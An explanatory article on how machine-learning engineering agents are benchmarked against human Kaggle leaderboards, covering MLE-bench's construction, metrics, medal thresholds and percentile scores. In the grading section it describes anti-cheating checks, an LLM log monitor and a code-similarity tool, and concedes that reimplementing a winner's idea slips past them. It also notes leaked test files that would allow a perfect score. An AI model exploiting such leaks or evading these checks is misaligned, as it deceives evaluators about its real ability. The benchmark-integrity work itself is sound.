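# Scoring machine-learning engineering agents against human Kaggle leaderboards

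## Kaggle competitions, leaderboards and the agents that enter them

A machine-learning engineering agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) inside a program that lets it write, run and revise code without human help to build a predictive model. Researchers often test these agents on finished competitions from Kaggle, Google's website where people compete to make the best predictions from a given dataset. Each finished competition has a leaderboard, a ranked list of human scores that sometimes has thousands of entries, and researchers can work out where an agent's later attempt would have ranked. A leaderboard-relative score expresses an agent's result by comparison with the human results in the same competition. Calculating one takes some care because competitions use different scoring formulas, and human scores can be much closer together in one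 competition than in another.

### From a dataset to a ranking

The organiser of a competition, often a company or a research group, publishes a training set and a test set. The training set contains examples with the right answers, or labels, such as medical records marked "ill" or "healthy". The test set contains further examples without their labels. Entrants train a model on the training set, use it to predict the missing labels in the test set, and upload the predictions as a file with one row per test example. Kaggle's *InClass Setup Guide*, written for teachers who run their own contests, explains that the scoring system compares this file with a solution file of true answers, which the organiser has already given Kaggle. The system matches the rows of the two files by their identifiers, then applies the competition metric, the formula that the organiser chose for scoring the contest.

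Everyone on Kaggle competes as a team, even people working alone. According to a copy of Kaggle's documentation on Hugging Face, a team may upload about five submissions a day whatever its size, though the limit varies. Submissions close at a deadline, typically weeks or months after the start. An agent that beats a leaderboard entry has therefore outscored a result that a team chose after many attempts.

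Kaggle competitions have two leaderboards. After each upload, Kaggle scores the predictions on one portion of the test set and posts the result on the public leaderboard, which everyone can see while the competition runs. Kaggle keeps the scores on the remaining rows secret, and entrants do not know which rows belong to which portion. Before the deadline, each team picks its final submissions, usually two, according to Banachewicz and Massaron's *The Kaggle Book*. Kaggle then reveals the scores on the secret rows, and the better of a team's final submissions sets its place on the private leaderboard, which decides the winners.

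Researchers who compare agents with humans generally use the private leaderboard. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's benchmark of 75 finished Kaggle competitions, does so because submissions sometimes overfit to the public leaderboard, meaning that they fit quirks of its particular examples that do not recur in new data. This can happen unintentionally. Suppose a team uploads 100 models that are all exactly 90% accurate, with independent errors, and the public portion has about 3,000 rows. By luck alone, the best-scoring model will show a public accuracy of more than 91%. If the team picks it for that score, the model's expected accuracy on new rows is still 90%.

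*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Results were more mixed among the best submissions, but the effects were typically small, for example less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had a tiny test set or a non-random split between public and private rows. The study leaves out competitions where the task is to predict a quantity, so its findings may not apply to all of Kaggle.

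Still, the private leaderboard would be the better choice even if nobody overfitted, because it is the one entrants were trying to do well on and it often uses far more data. In one speech-recognition contest that is also part of MLE-bench, Roelofs and colleagues list 3,171 public test examples and 155,365 private ones. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about half a percentage point on the public set and less than a tenth of a point on the private set. When many teams have nearly equal scores, a chance deviation of half a point can move a team far up or down the ranking.

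### Three metrics

Three common metrics recur in the examples. For the first two, suppose a model estimates the probability that each of four patients is ill. It gives the two ill patients 0.9 and 0.4, and the two healthy ones 0.6 and 0.1.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well the model puts cases in order. ("ROC" stands for receiver operating characteristic, a curve that shows how many true and false alarms a model raises as its alarm threshold moves.) The area equals the share of ill–healthy pairs in which the ill patient has the higher estimate, with ties counting half. Here the model orders three of the four pairs correctly:

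AUC = 3/4 = 0.75

Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order counts, so halving all four estimates would leave the AUC unchanged.

Log loss measures how good the predicted probabilities are. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For the two ill patients, p is 0.9 and 0.4. For the healthy ones, it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

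Log loss = −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.9)/4 ≈ 0.51

A perfect model scores 0, and there is no upper limit. A single confident mistake, with p = 0.01, contributes 4.6 before averaging.

Root mean squared error, or RMSE, is for tasks where the answer is a quantity, such as the price of a house. Square each error, average the squares and take the root. With two predictions that miss by $3,000 and $4,000:

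RMSE = √((3,000² + 4,000²)/2) ≈ $3,536

The score is in the same units as the quantity being predicted, so the same predictions would score 3.536 if the organiser recorded prices in thousands of dollars.

A metric's direction, meaning whether a higher or lower score is better, is easy to get wrong. Higher is better for AUC, while lower is better for log loss and RMSE. While developing an early benchmark, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023, *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*) saw an agent try to increase its percentage error because the task description didn't say that lower was better. Evaluation code usually handles direction with a sign. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses a factor d that equals +1 for metrics to maximise and −1 for metrics to minimise, so d × (score − reference) is positive whenever the score improves on the reference.

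Many competitions use more unusual metrics. One chemistry competition in MLE-bench takes the logarithm of the average error for each type of interaction between atoms, then averages those logarithms across the types. Lower scores are better, and a perfect entry scores about −20.72.

### What an agent does in a run

An agent receives roughly what a human entrant would: the task description, the training data, the unlabelled test data and the name of the metric. It writes and runs code that sets aside part of the training data, trains a model on the rest, and calculates the metric on the part set aside, which gives the validation score. The agent revises and reruns the code, and eventually leaves a file of predictions for grading. In MLE-bench, it has up to 24 hours per competition and does not see its test score while it works, so it must judge its progress by the validation score, as people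 do with the public leaderboard.

The language model is only half of this. The other half is the scaffold, the program around the model that decides what to ask it, which tools to give it and which result to submit. Chan and colleagues ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in three scaffolds and saw quite different behaviour. Two general-purpose scaffolds, MLAB and OpenHands, tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. The third, AIDE, kept prompting the model for a better solution until time ran out or it reached a cap on the number of attempts. (The cap is 500 programs in the paper's text and 2,000 steps in its table of settings.)

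AIDE is worth following in detail, since Ko and colleagues describe it as the base of most later agents of this kind. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat the whole job as a search for one good program. If s is a program and h(s) its validation score, the aim is to find

s* = arg max h(s),

the program with the highest h, with the sign flipped where lower is better. AIDE stores every program it has tried in a tree. Each node is a complete script with its score, and each branch leads from a script to a revised version of it. A fixed rule, with no language model involved, picks the next step:

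- If there are still too few first attempts, draft a new program from scratch.
- If a program has crashed and AIDE has not yet used up its allowance of repairs on that branch, debug it.
- Otherwise, improve the best working program.

To draft a solution, the language model outlines a short plan and then writes a single script. To repair a script, it gets the error messages. To improve one, it must propose exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), so that any difference in the score is attributable to that change. The prompt includes a short preview of the data and a summary of earlier attempts with their scores. It leaves out the full history, which would eventually make the prompt too long for the model.

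Suppose the metric is AUC and the rule calls for three drafts. The first scores 0.91, the second crashes and the third scores 0.88. AIDE repairs the crashed script, which then scores 0.93. That is now the best node, so AIDE makes its next change there. Switching to a new optimiser lowers the score to 0.92, so AIDE keeps that version in the tree but doesn't develop it further. It returns to the 0.93 script and adds regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), which raises the score to 0.94. After perhaps hundreds of such steps, AIDE submits the predictions of the program with the best validation score.

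An agent can choose the wrong attempt as its best. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with AIDE for 100 hours and graded its current best attempt every hour, the number of competitions in which that attempt reached medal level sometimes fell. They attributed this to AIDE's imperfect way of choosing its best attempt. Picking the top validation score out of hundreds presumably favors lucky attempts, just as picking the top public score does.

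An agent's score also depends on luck. The language model samples its output partly at random, and training a predictive model usually involves chance too, so two runs of the same agent on the same competition can get very different scores. Researchers therefore repeat the run and report an average. Each repetition is called a seed, after the number that starts a random-number generator. MLE-bench normally uses three seeds, but it used 16 and 36 for two of the agents. More seeds would be better, but running one seed of all 75 competitions at 24 hours each takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor.

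### Why raw scores are not enough

Suppose an agent scores an AUC of 0.98 in one competition and a log loss of 0.30 in another. The average, 0.64, is meaningless because AUC rises as a model improves, while log loss falls. Flipping the sign of one score would not fix this, because a change of 0.01 in AUC is not equivalent to a change of 0.01 in log loss.

Readers also can't tell from either number alone whether the agent did well. If one patient in ten is ill, a model that knows only this base rate and assigns everyone a probability of 0.1 gets a log loss of 0.33, so an agent that scores 0.30 has barely improved on it. If half the patients are ill, assigning everyone 0.5 gets 0.69, and 0.30 is a large improvement. Similarly, the AUC of 0.98 might win a competition in which the best human reached 0.97, but place near the bottom of one in which hundreds of teams passed 0.99.

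Methods for scoring an agent against a human leaderboard use either rank or distance. Rank-based methods count how many human entries the agent's score beats, or check whether the score would have earned a medal. Distance-based methods set two reference results, called anchors, such as the worst and best human scores, and measure how far the agent gets from one towards the other.

MLAgentBench, introduced by Huang and colleagues in October 2023, was the first well-known benchmark for these agents. It gave the agent starter code for most tasks and counted a run as a success if the final result was more than 10% better than that code's average performance. This rule needs no human data and works with any metric whose direction is known, but its difficulty depends heavily on the baseline. For four tasks the starter code did not run by itself, so the benchmark used random guessing as the baseline.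 On film reviews, that baseline was an accuracy of 0.50, so anything above 0.55 would pass if the 10% is read as a relative gain. With a baseline of 0.92, the agent would need an accuracy above 1.01, which is impossible. In the final version, which had 13 tasks (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), the best agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs on average, with rates for individual tasks ranging from 100% on well-known older datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle challenges. A comparison with human results would have helped to show how much of that spread came from the agents and how much from the difficulty of the threshold.

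In April 2024, Weco AI reported the percentage of human competitors that its agent, AIDE, outperformed on a set of Kaggle tasks. Jiang and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that leaderboard positions, unlike raw metrics, have similar distributions across competitions, so a simple average makes sense. MLE-bench followed in October 2024 with a harder and more varied set of competitions, and kept each competition's own metric. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, notes that MLE-bench compared every score with a snapshot of the human leaderboard because the metrics vary from task to task.

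## How MLE-bench turns a finished competition into a test

MLE-bench runs offline, so an agent never contacts Kaggle. For each competition, Chan and colleagues packaged the description from Kaggle's website, a dataset, a program that grades submissions, and a saved copy of the human leaderboard.

### Choosing the competitions

Chan and colleagues began with Meta Kaggle, a public dataset about Kaggle's activity, which listed 5,673 completed competitions in May 2024. Most were community competitions, which users set up themselves and Kaggle vets less strictly. Excluding these left 586, which engineers reviewed by hand. At least two engineers screened each competition in the final set. They kept 75 for the main test and another 7 on which developers can try out an agent without tuning it to that test.

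A competition qualified only if it required skills that machine-learning engineers still use and its description was understandable without the discussion forum. The metric had to be computable on a local machine, the answers had to fit in a CSV file (a plain-text table), and the data licence had to allow reuse. The training and test sets also had to come from the same distribution, so that a new test set cut from the training data would resemble the old one. The engineers selecting competitions avoided datasets that are popular outside Kaggle, such as the MNIST handwritten digits, because language models are more likely to have been trained on them.

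These criteria favour well-defined problems. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research may not have a clear problem statement, and that researchers often have to work out the dataset and metric themselves.

The engineers also gave each competition a complexity level. They estimated how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, leaving out the time spent training models:

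- Low: under 2 hours (22 competitions)
- Medium: 2 to 10 hours (38 competitions)
- High: more than 10 hours (15 competitions)

The levels depend on judgement, because nobody timed an engineer. *Towards Adaptive ML Benchmarks* (2025) rated the same 75 competitions by different criteria and changed the level of 24, though only one moved from easy to hard. A sensible solution is also much easier to achieve than a medal, which depends on how good the other entrants were. That may be why OpenAI's o1-preview model, running in AIDE, won medals about as often at the High level (10.0% of attempts) as at Medium (8.8%).

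Porting competitions by hand is slow, and some later projects automate it. In *MLExpert* (2026), agents search 11,649 Meta Kaggle entries for finished competitions with at least 50 teams and no more than 200 GB of data. They then write the data-preparation and scoring code, run it, and fix whatever fails.

### Making a new test set

Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition ends. Chan and colleagues could keep the original test set where the labels were public, but their list of datasets shows only four such competitions. For the other 71, they made a new test set from the training data, whose labels anyone can download. By default, they moved 10% of the training examples into the new test set and gave the agent the rest.

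Holding out 10% of the training data as a test set doesn't always make sense. A contest on predicting New York taxi fares has about 55 million training rows, so 10% would be more than 5 million. Kaggle's own test set had 9,914 rows, and Chan and colleagues kept that size. For small datasets, 10% is too little. A kidney-imaging contest has eight labelled images, and three of them go into the test set. A contest on reading ancient scrolls has three labelled samples, and one goes into the test set.

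The split between training and test data must also preserve the nature of the task. If scans of the same patient appeared in both sets, an agent could do well by recognising the patient. For a contest on lung disease, Chan and colleagues therefore kept all of each patient's scans in the same set. For a fashion retailer's contest on predicting purchases, they used the last seven days of data as the test set, because a random selection of purchases would not test forecasting.

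Among ten competitions listed in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the resulting test sets range in size from 29 images to 100,000 table rows. In one of the ten, a contest on telling icebergs from ships in radar images, the agent has to classify 321 test images, whereas Kaggle's entrants had to classify about 8,400.

Chan and colleagues checked that a new test set resembled the original by grading Kaggle's example submission on both and looking for similar scores. This check is fairly weak because an example submission often has the same placeholder value in every row. Its score therefore reflects the mix of answers in the test set and is a poor measure of how hard those answers are to predict. More usefully, they report that gold-level submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard.

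### Grading and validation

Chan and colleagues wrote a grader for each competition, based on the metric in its description. Every submission is a CSV file, even for competitions in which Kaggle's entrants had to submit a program. The grader calculates a raw score by comparing the file with the hidden answers. It then looks up that score in a snapshot of the private leaderboard, which Chan and colleagues saved between May and August 2024. Because the snapshot is fixed, agents tested years apart are compared with the same human scores.

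While it works, the agent can send its file to a validation server, a small program on the same machine. The server confirms that the file is valid or returns an error message, for example if a column is missing. The agent can use the server any number of times, but unlike Kaggle's public leaderboard, the server never returns a score.

Many agents in the original experiments made poor use of the server that checks whether a submission is valid. Chan and colleagues found that agents did not always call it, although their instructions encouraged them to. The o1-preview agent left a submission file in 98.4% of its runs, but only 82.8% of runs produced a valid one.

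### The default run and the rules

The standard machine has 36 virtual CPUs, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10, a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. The time limit is 24 hours per competition. Developers should repeat the whole test with at least three seeds and report the average with its standard error.

Developers may depart from these defaults if they disclose it. Chan and colleagues ask them to state the model, scaffold, hardware and running time, whether the agent had internet access, and whether its prompts contained any Kaggle solutions. Some departures are large. In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) gave their agent six hours, 12 virtual CPUs and an A100, a considerably faster GPU than the default.

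GPT-4o in AIDE, an early agent, won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these gaps are within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues found no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. The result probably reflects GPT-4o more than the benchmark, since an agent that trains bigger models, or several at once, has more to gain from extra hardware. Extra time helped somewhat, with the medal rate rising to 11.8% when the agent had 100 hours.

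Agents must follow two main rules. They must make their predictions with a model they have trained, so they may not fill in the answers from their own knowledge. They also may not look at other people's solutions, many of which are on Kaggle or GitHub.

The first check for cheating uses a language model to search the agent's logs and code for signs that the agent wrote the submission by hand, called another language model for help, or tried to reach data or code without permission. Chan and colleagues ran this check on every medal-winning submission using GPT-4o mini, a small model. It flagged too many submissions, including 14.1% of o1-preview's medal winners as handwritten. People reviewed all the flags and judged every one to be a false alarm. The tool can help narrow down what people should read, but they still need to check its verdicts, and the experiment doesn't show how many real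 violations it would miss.

The second check is for copied code. A program called Dolos compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks (shared documents of code and notes) from the same competition. It breaks the code into tokens, its smallest meaningful units, ignoring variable names, and measures how many 23-token sequences the two files share. Chan and colleagues disqualify a submission with a similarity above 60% and flag it for review. None of the medal-winning submissions reached that level. However, an agent that writes new code to implement a winner's idea would pass, and the researchers concede that such borrowing is difficult to detect.

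### One competition from start to finish

The chemistry contest with the logarithmic metric illustrates how the steps work together. A group of British universities ran it on Kaggle in 2019 with $30,000 in prizes. Entrants had to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule. Quantum-mechanical calculations can determine this strength, but they take days or weeks per molecule.

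Kaggle's training set has 4.66 million atom pairs, and MLE-bench moves a tenth of the data to a new test set. It splits the data by molecule, so no molecule appears in both sets. Several accompanying files also need attention. One of them, which Kaggle supplied only for the training molecules, breaks each answer into four physical components that add up to it. If that file still covered the molecules moved to the test set, an agent could add up the four components for each pair and get a perfect score.

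MLE-bench's preparation script made the opposite mistake with the file of atomic coordinates. Kaggle gave entrants the three-dimensional coordinates of the atoms in both the training and the test molecules. The script left out the coordinates for the test molecules, so agents had to predict interactions without knowing the molecules' shapes. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) restores the missing coordinates without changing the split or the answers.

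The agent first reads the description, which still includes the 2019 deadlines and prize list. Its prompt gives the benchmark's own instructions priority wherever they conflict with the description. The agent then trains a model and writes a file named submission.csv, with one column for each atom pair's identifier and one for the predicted strength. The file must be in a particular folder or the attempt fails.

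The grader then applies the logarithmic metric. With MAE for the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors) on each of the T types of interaction, the formula is:

score = (ln MAE₁ + ln MAE₂ + … + ln MAE_T)/T

Suppose there were only two types, with average errors of 0.5 and 0.2. The score would be (−0.69 − 1.61)/2 = −1.15. Halving either error would improve it by 0.35, to −1.50. The organisers chose this formula so that the same percentage cut in error counts equally for every type, however large or small its errors usually are.

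Finally, the grader writes a report on the submission. Its fields are:

- the competition's identifier, the location of the submitted file and the time of grading
- whether a file exists and whether it is valid
- the raw score, and whether lower is better
- the scores needed for a gold, silver or bronze medal, and the median human score
- whether the submission beat the median, and whether it earned a gold, silver or bronze medal, or any medal at all

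An invalid file gets no raw score and no medal, but the attempt still counts in the average. Chan and colleagues' main results are the percentages of attempts with a "yes" in fields such as "valid submission" and "any medal".

The missing coordinates are one of several known faults. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* also repairs three competitions in which the supplied files leaked test information. The benchmark's maintainers have publicly listed such problems but postponed the repairs, because changing a task would make new results incomparable with those already on the public leaderboard. They plan to release the fixes together as a second version, but there was no sign of it in early December 2026. In October, *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) still described MLE-bench as the original set of 75 competitions.

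### The Lite split

Running all 75 competitions takes a lot of storage and compute. The datasets take up 3.3 terabytes, and a single seed with o1-preview in AIDE used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. Chan and colleagues therefore offer MLE-bench Lite, a subset of the 22 low-complexity competitions. Its datasets take up 158 GB, including 116 GB for one competition on detecting skin cancer. At 24 hours per competition, one seed takes 528 GPU-hours, compared with 1,800 for the full set.

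Many papers report results on Lite alone, mainly because of cost, and some use only part of it. *EurekAgent* (2026) covers seven of Lite's 22 competitions, with one run of each, and reports a medal rate of 85.71%. That is six medals out of seven, so one different result would have moved the rate by 14 percentage points. *Praxist* (2026) covers all 75 competitions in the full benchmark.

Lite seems to be a good guide to which agents are better. Kulibaba and colleagues found a correlation of 0.967 between agents' scores on Lite and on the full benchmark. The correlation is high partly because the Lite competitions make up 29% of the full set, and because a sample that includes both very weak and very strong agents tends to produce a high correlation. However, an agent's Lite score is a poor estimate of its full score. The o1-preview agent won medals in 34.3% of attempts on the low-complexity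 competitions and 16.9% overall, so Lite and full results should never be compared as if they measured the same thing.

### Related suites

Other researchers have kept the basic idea and changed parts of the design. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these suites. It has more than 200 competitions: 68 from MLE-bench, 74 from an earlier benchmark called DSBench and 75 that the team prepared, minus duplicates. The team reserves 150 of them for training agents and 50 for testing. Training is a large part of the purpose, since agents can learn by reinforcement, trying things and being rewarded for what works.

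MLE-Dojo differs most from MLE-bench in the feedback it gives agents. At each step the agent picks an action, such as requesting information about the task, checking some code for errors, or running the code in full. A full run produces a submission, and the agent immediately sees its raw score and its position relative to the human leaderboard. In the main experiments, the agent had 15 steps and up to 12 hours, with no separate limit on submissions. It can therefore adjust its work to the same labels that determine its result, which an agent in MLE-bench can't do if its developers follow the standard procedure. Scores from the two suites therefore aren't directly comparable, even on the competitions they share.

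*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) is much smaller than MLE-bench. It has four competitions, all with tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), and gives an agent 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds. Running the whole suite cost around $10. The hidden test labels are stored outside the agent's workspace, and the agent has no internet access. Pinchuk also chose language models whose training data ended before the competitions began, so they can't have seen the winners' solutions. Models tested on MLE-bench may have seen winning solutions, because its competitions are old and public.

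Pinchuk also handles failure differently, reporting the median of each model's first five successful runs and giving the success rate separately, so a model that often crashes can still get a high performance score. In MLE-bench, every crash that leaves no valid file lowers the medal rate. TML-bench scores models against each other rather than against human results, giving the best model in each setting 1 and the worst 0. A model's score can therefore change when another model joins the comparison, even if its own predictions stay the same.

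Kulibaba and colleagues built Kompete-bench to avoid MLE-bench's newly created test sets. It includes 15 competitions from MLE-bench Lite, each with at most 1 GB of data, for which Kaggle still accepts late submissions. The researchers upload the agent's predictions to Kaggle, which scores them on the original hidden labels, so agents and humans are scored on the same test data. However, the benchmark depends on Kaggle keeping those competitions open to late submissions.

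The other 11 competitions in Kompete-bench date from 2024 and 2025. Kulibaba and colleagues added them because the human entrants had almost the same tools and software libraries as today's agents, unlike people who entered a contest in 2013. No agent they tested won a medal on these newer competitions, so they reported the percentage of human entrants that each agent beat.

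## Scoring by rank with medals, medians and percentiles

The simplest way to compare an agent's raw score with a human leaderboard is to count the teams that did better. If b teams have better scores than the agent, its rank is

r = b + 1

Medals, the above-median rate and percentiles are all based on this rank. A medal depends only on whether the rank falls within a limit, while a percentile uses the rank itself.

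### Medal limits

Kaggle awards medals according to the final ranking, with limits that depend on how many teams entered. Chan and colleagues use the same limits in MLE-bench:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10 plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 plus 0.2% of all teams |

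The medal thresholds use both fixed numbers of teams ("top 10") and percentages of all teams ("top 10%"). The extra 0.2% for gold adds one place for every 500 teams.

A contest on detecting insults in online comments has a leaderboard of 50 teams, which gives these limits:

- Gold: 10% of 50, so rank 5
- Silver: 20% of 50, so rank 10
- Bronze: 40% of 50, so rank 20

A contest on telling photos of dogs from photos of cats has 1,315 teams. Rounding down gives:

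- Gold: 10 + 0.2% of 1,315 = 12.63, so rank 12
- Silver: 5% of 1,315 = 65.75, so rank 65
- Bronze: 10% of 1,315 = 131.5, so rank 131

A gold medal therefore requires a place in the top 10% of the small field, but in the top 1% of the large one. Chan and colleagues explain that the limits vary so that a given medal reflects a similar level of achievement in every competition. This equivalence is an assumption, though it is plausible if large competitions attract more casual entrants. The share of teams that win any medal also falls from 40% in a field of 250 to 10% in a field of 1,000, because 100th place is the cutoff for bronze at both sizes.

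To apply the limits offline, researchers look up the score at each limiting rank in the saved leaderboard. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* does this for gold, and *MLZero* (2025) lists the scores for all three medals and the median. In these four competitions, higher is better:

| Competition | Median | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults in online comments | 0.7784 | 0.7911 | 0.8231 | 0.8332 |
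| Requests for free pizza | 0.5996 | 0.6921 | 0.7648 | 0.9791 |
| Toxic comments | 0.9808 | 0.9864 | 0.9867 | 0.9874 |
| Cacti in aerial photos | 0.9991 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The gap between the silver and gold thresholds is 0.2143 in the pizza contest and 0.0007 in the toxic comments contest. An agent could improve its pizza score by 0.2 and still have a silver medal, while a change in the fourth decimal place could change its medal for toxic comments.

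The medal rate is MLE-bench's headline number:

medal rate = 100 × (attempts that earn any medal) / (all attempts, valid or not)

An agent that attempts all 75 competitions with three seeds each makes 225 attempts, so 45 medals would give it a medal rate of 20%. A gold counts the same as a bronze. Chan and colleagues apply the medal limits to all 75 competitions, although Kaggle did not award medals in every one.

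The o1-preview agent's medal rate of 16.9% consisted of 9.4% gold, 4.1% silver and 3.4% bronze. This mix is strange by human standards, since only 12 of the 131 medals in a field of 1,315 teams are gold. The agent apparently tended either to outscore almost every team or to win no medal.

Papers also label their medal columns differently. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent from Meta, uses "Bronze+" for bronze or better. The same results could therefore give a "Bronze" rate of 3.4%, counting only bronze medals, and a "Bronze+" rate of 16.9%.

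### The above-median rate

The above-median rate has a lower bar:

above-median rate = 100 × (attempts that beat the median human score) / (all attempts)

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a submission as above the median only if its score is strictly better than the median. All medal cutoffs lie within the top 40% of the field, so an attempt that wins a medal also beats the median unless a large part of the field is tied. The o1-preview agent beat the median in 29.4% of attempts, well above its medal rate.

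Some papers describe scoring above the median in grander terms. *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agent surpassed human-level performance in 48.4% of tasks, but this is its above-median rate. Its medal rate was 36.4%.

The medal rate and the above-median rate can rank agents differently. Zhou and colleagues ran several models on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite in ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and running code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the median in seven competitions (31.8%) and won a medal in all seven. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the median in ten (45.5%) but won medals in only five (22.7%). With so few competitions, the difference could easily be luck.

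### Percentiles and their variants

A percentile is the share of the leaderboard that the agent beats:

percentile = 100 × (teams with worse scores) / (teams on the leaderboard)

Ko and colleagues define it this way. Du and colleagues call the same measure the "beat ratio". Other papers calculate it from the rank, using slightly different formulas.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues use

percentile rank = 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1)

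where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's rank. First place gets 100 and last place gets 0. If N includes the agent's own entry, this is exactly the share of the other entries that it beats.

Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AGENTGA*, report a measure that they call "Exceeds % of Human":

Exceeds % of Human = 100(1 − r/N)

where r is the rank and N is the number of teams. Fifth place in a field of 50 gets 90 by this formula and 91.8 by the previous one. First place gets 98 rather than 100. In a field of 1,315 teams, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.1, so this only matters for small leaderboards.

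MLE-Dojo's HumanRank score differs more because it uses both of Kaggle's leaderboards. Qiang and colleagues find the agent's position p on each leaderboard, calculate 1 − p/N, and average the two results:

HumanRank = ½ × [(1 − p_public/N) + (1 − p_private/N)]

An agent that would place 200th out of 1,000 on the public leaderboard and 300th on the private one gets a HumanRank of (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, which papers often multiply by 100. Qiang and colleagues average the two rankings to prevent bias between the leaderboards. But half the score then comes from the public ranking, which entrants could tune their models to. A HumanRank of 75 is therefore not quite equivalent to a percentile of 75 on the private leaderboard.

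Qiang and colleagues wanted a score that could also serve as a training reward, and medals were too coarse for that. An agent that moves from 900th to 400th out of 1,000 has improved a great deal but still has no medal. They state that a higher raw score always brings a higher HumanRank, but HumanRank rises only when the agent overtakes another team.

How researchers treat ties can matter more than which formula they choose. In the contest on spotting cacti, 150 of 1,221 teams shared a perfect score, and an agent matched it. The agent's percentile is 87.7% (1,071/1,221) if only worse scores count as beaten, but 100% if all tied entries share first place.

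### Order without distance

All these measures depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose three teams have RMSEs of 10, 11 and 20, and the agent has 10.5, so it beats two of the three. If the organiser had used mean squared error instead, the teams would have 100, 121 and 400, and the agent 110.25. It would still beat two of the three.

The same is true of any function g that preserves order, meaning that g(x) > g(y) exactly when x > y. Replacing every score x with g(x) leaves the number of better teams unchanged, so the rank, medal and percentile stay the same. The size of the gaps between scores also has no effect. If the last team's error were 2,000 rather than 20, the agent's percentile would be the same, although a distance-based score would change.

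Some changes of metric alter the order of the models, so an agent's rank still depends on what the organiser decided to reward. The chemistry contest, for example, used a logarithmic metric. If one model has errors of 0.5 and 0.2 on two types of interaction, and another has 0.7 and 0.1, the first has the lower plain average (0.35 against 0.40), but the second has the lower average of the logarithms (−1.33 against −1.15).

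Tan and colleagues show how ranks and scores can move differently. Their system, AGENTGA, repeatedly launches an agent in a fresh workspace and lets it inspect the files of earlier successful runs. They tested it on 16 tabular-data competitions, each with 1,174 to 4,978 teams. After all the runs finished, they uploaded the chosen predictions to Kaggle and recorded the official ranks.

AGENTGA scored higher than 71.13% of human teams on average, compared with 57.61% for AIDE using the same language model and 57.89% for AutoGluon, a program that builds models automatically without a language model. AGENTGA ranked above AIDE in 14 of the 16 competitions. A version of AGENTGA whose agents always started from scratch reached 65.76%, and a single long-running agent reached 61.20%, so both repeated fresh runs and inherited files may have helped. AGENTGA had an advantage over AIDE, which ran for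 its default 20 steps and used about a thousandth as many tokens.

Tan and colleagues warn that the percentage gives a position on the leaderboard and doesn't measure how much better the predictions are, so it doesn't show that AGENTGA's predictions were 13.5% better than AIDE's. In their own runs on a practice contest called Playground S3E24, one version of the agent's solution scored 0.87862 and ranked 123rd, and a later version scored 0.87898 and ranked 18th. An improvement of 0.00036 moved the agent up 105 places and raised the percentage from 93.56 to 99.06.

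Earlier in the same run, an improvement of 0.00262 had moved the solution from 557th to 363rd. This improvement was about seven times as large as the later one, but it raised the percentage by only 10 points, less than twice as much. In another contest, where lower scores are better, five versions with errors from 0.24775 to 0.25063 all ranked 880th. No human teams scored in that range, so reducing the error by more than 1% did not improve the rank.

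### The same submissions by medal and by percentile

Ko and colleagues compared medals with percentiles on 306 final submissions. These came from six search methods, each run with three seeds on each of 17 MLE-bench Lite competitions. One method was ordinary AIDE. The other five used a model that predicts a program's output without running it, so the agent could compare several candidate programs before choosing one to run. In Fusion, for instance, the agent combined ideas from the candidates into a new program, and in Pairwise it compared them two at a time.

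Each method made 51 attempts:

| Method | Gold medals | Any medal | Invalid submissions | Mean percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base AIDE | 6 | 11 | 11 | 36.9 |
| Sequential | 6 | 11 | 5 | 41.1 |
| Pairwise | 8 | 14 | 4 | 42.8 |
| Fusion | 3 | 11 | 2 | 47.2 |
| Best-of-N | 3 | 9 | 6 | 39.5 |
| UCB | 5 | 11 | 6 | 45.1 |

Base AIDE won gold in 11.8% of attempts and Fusion in 5.9%, but Fusion's mean percentile was 10.4 points higher. The two tied on MLE-bench's usual measure, which counts any medal.

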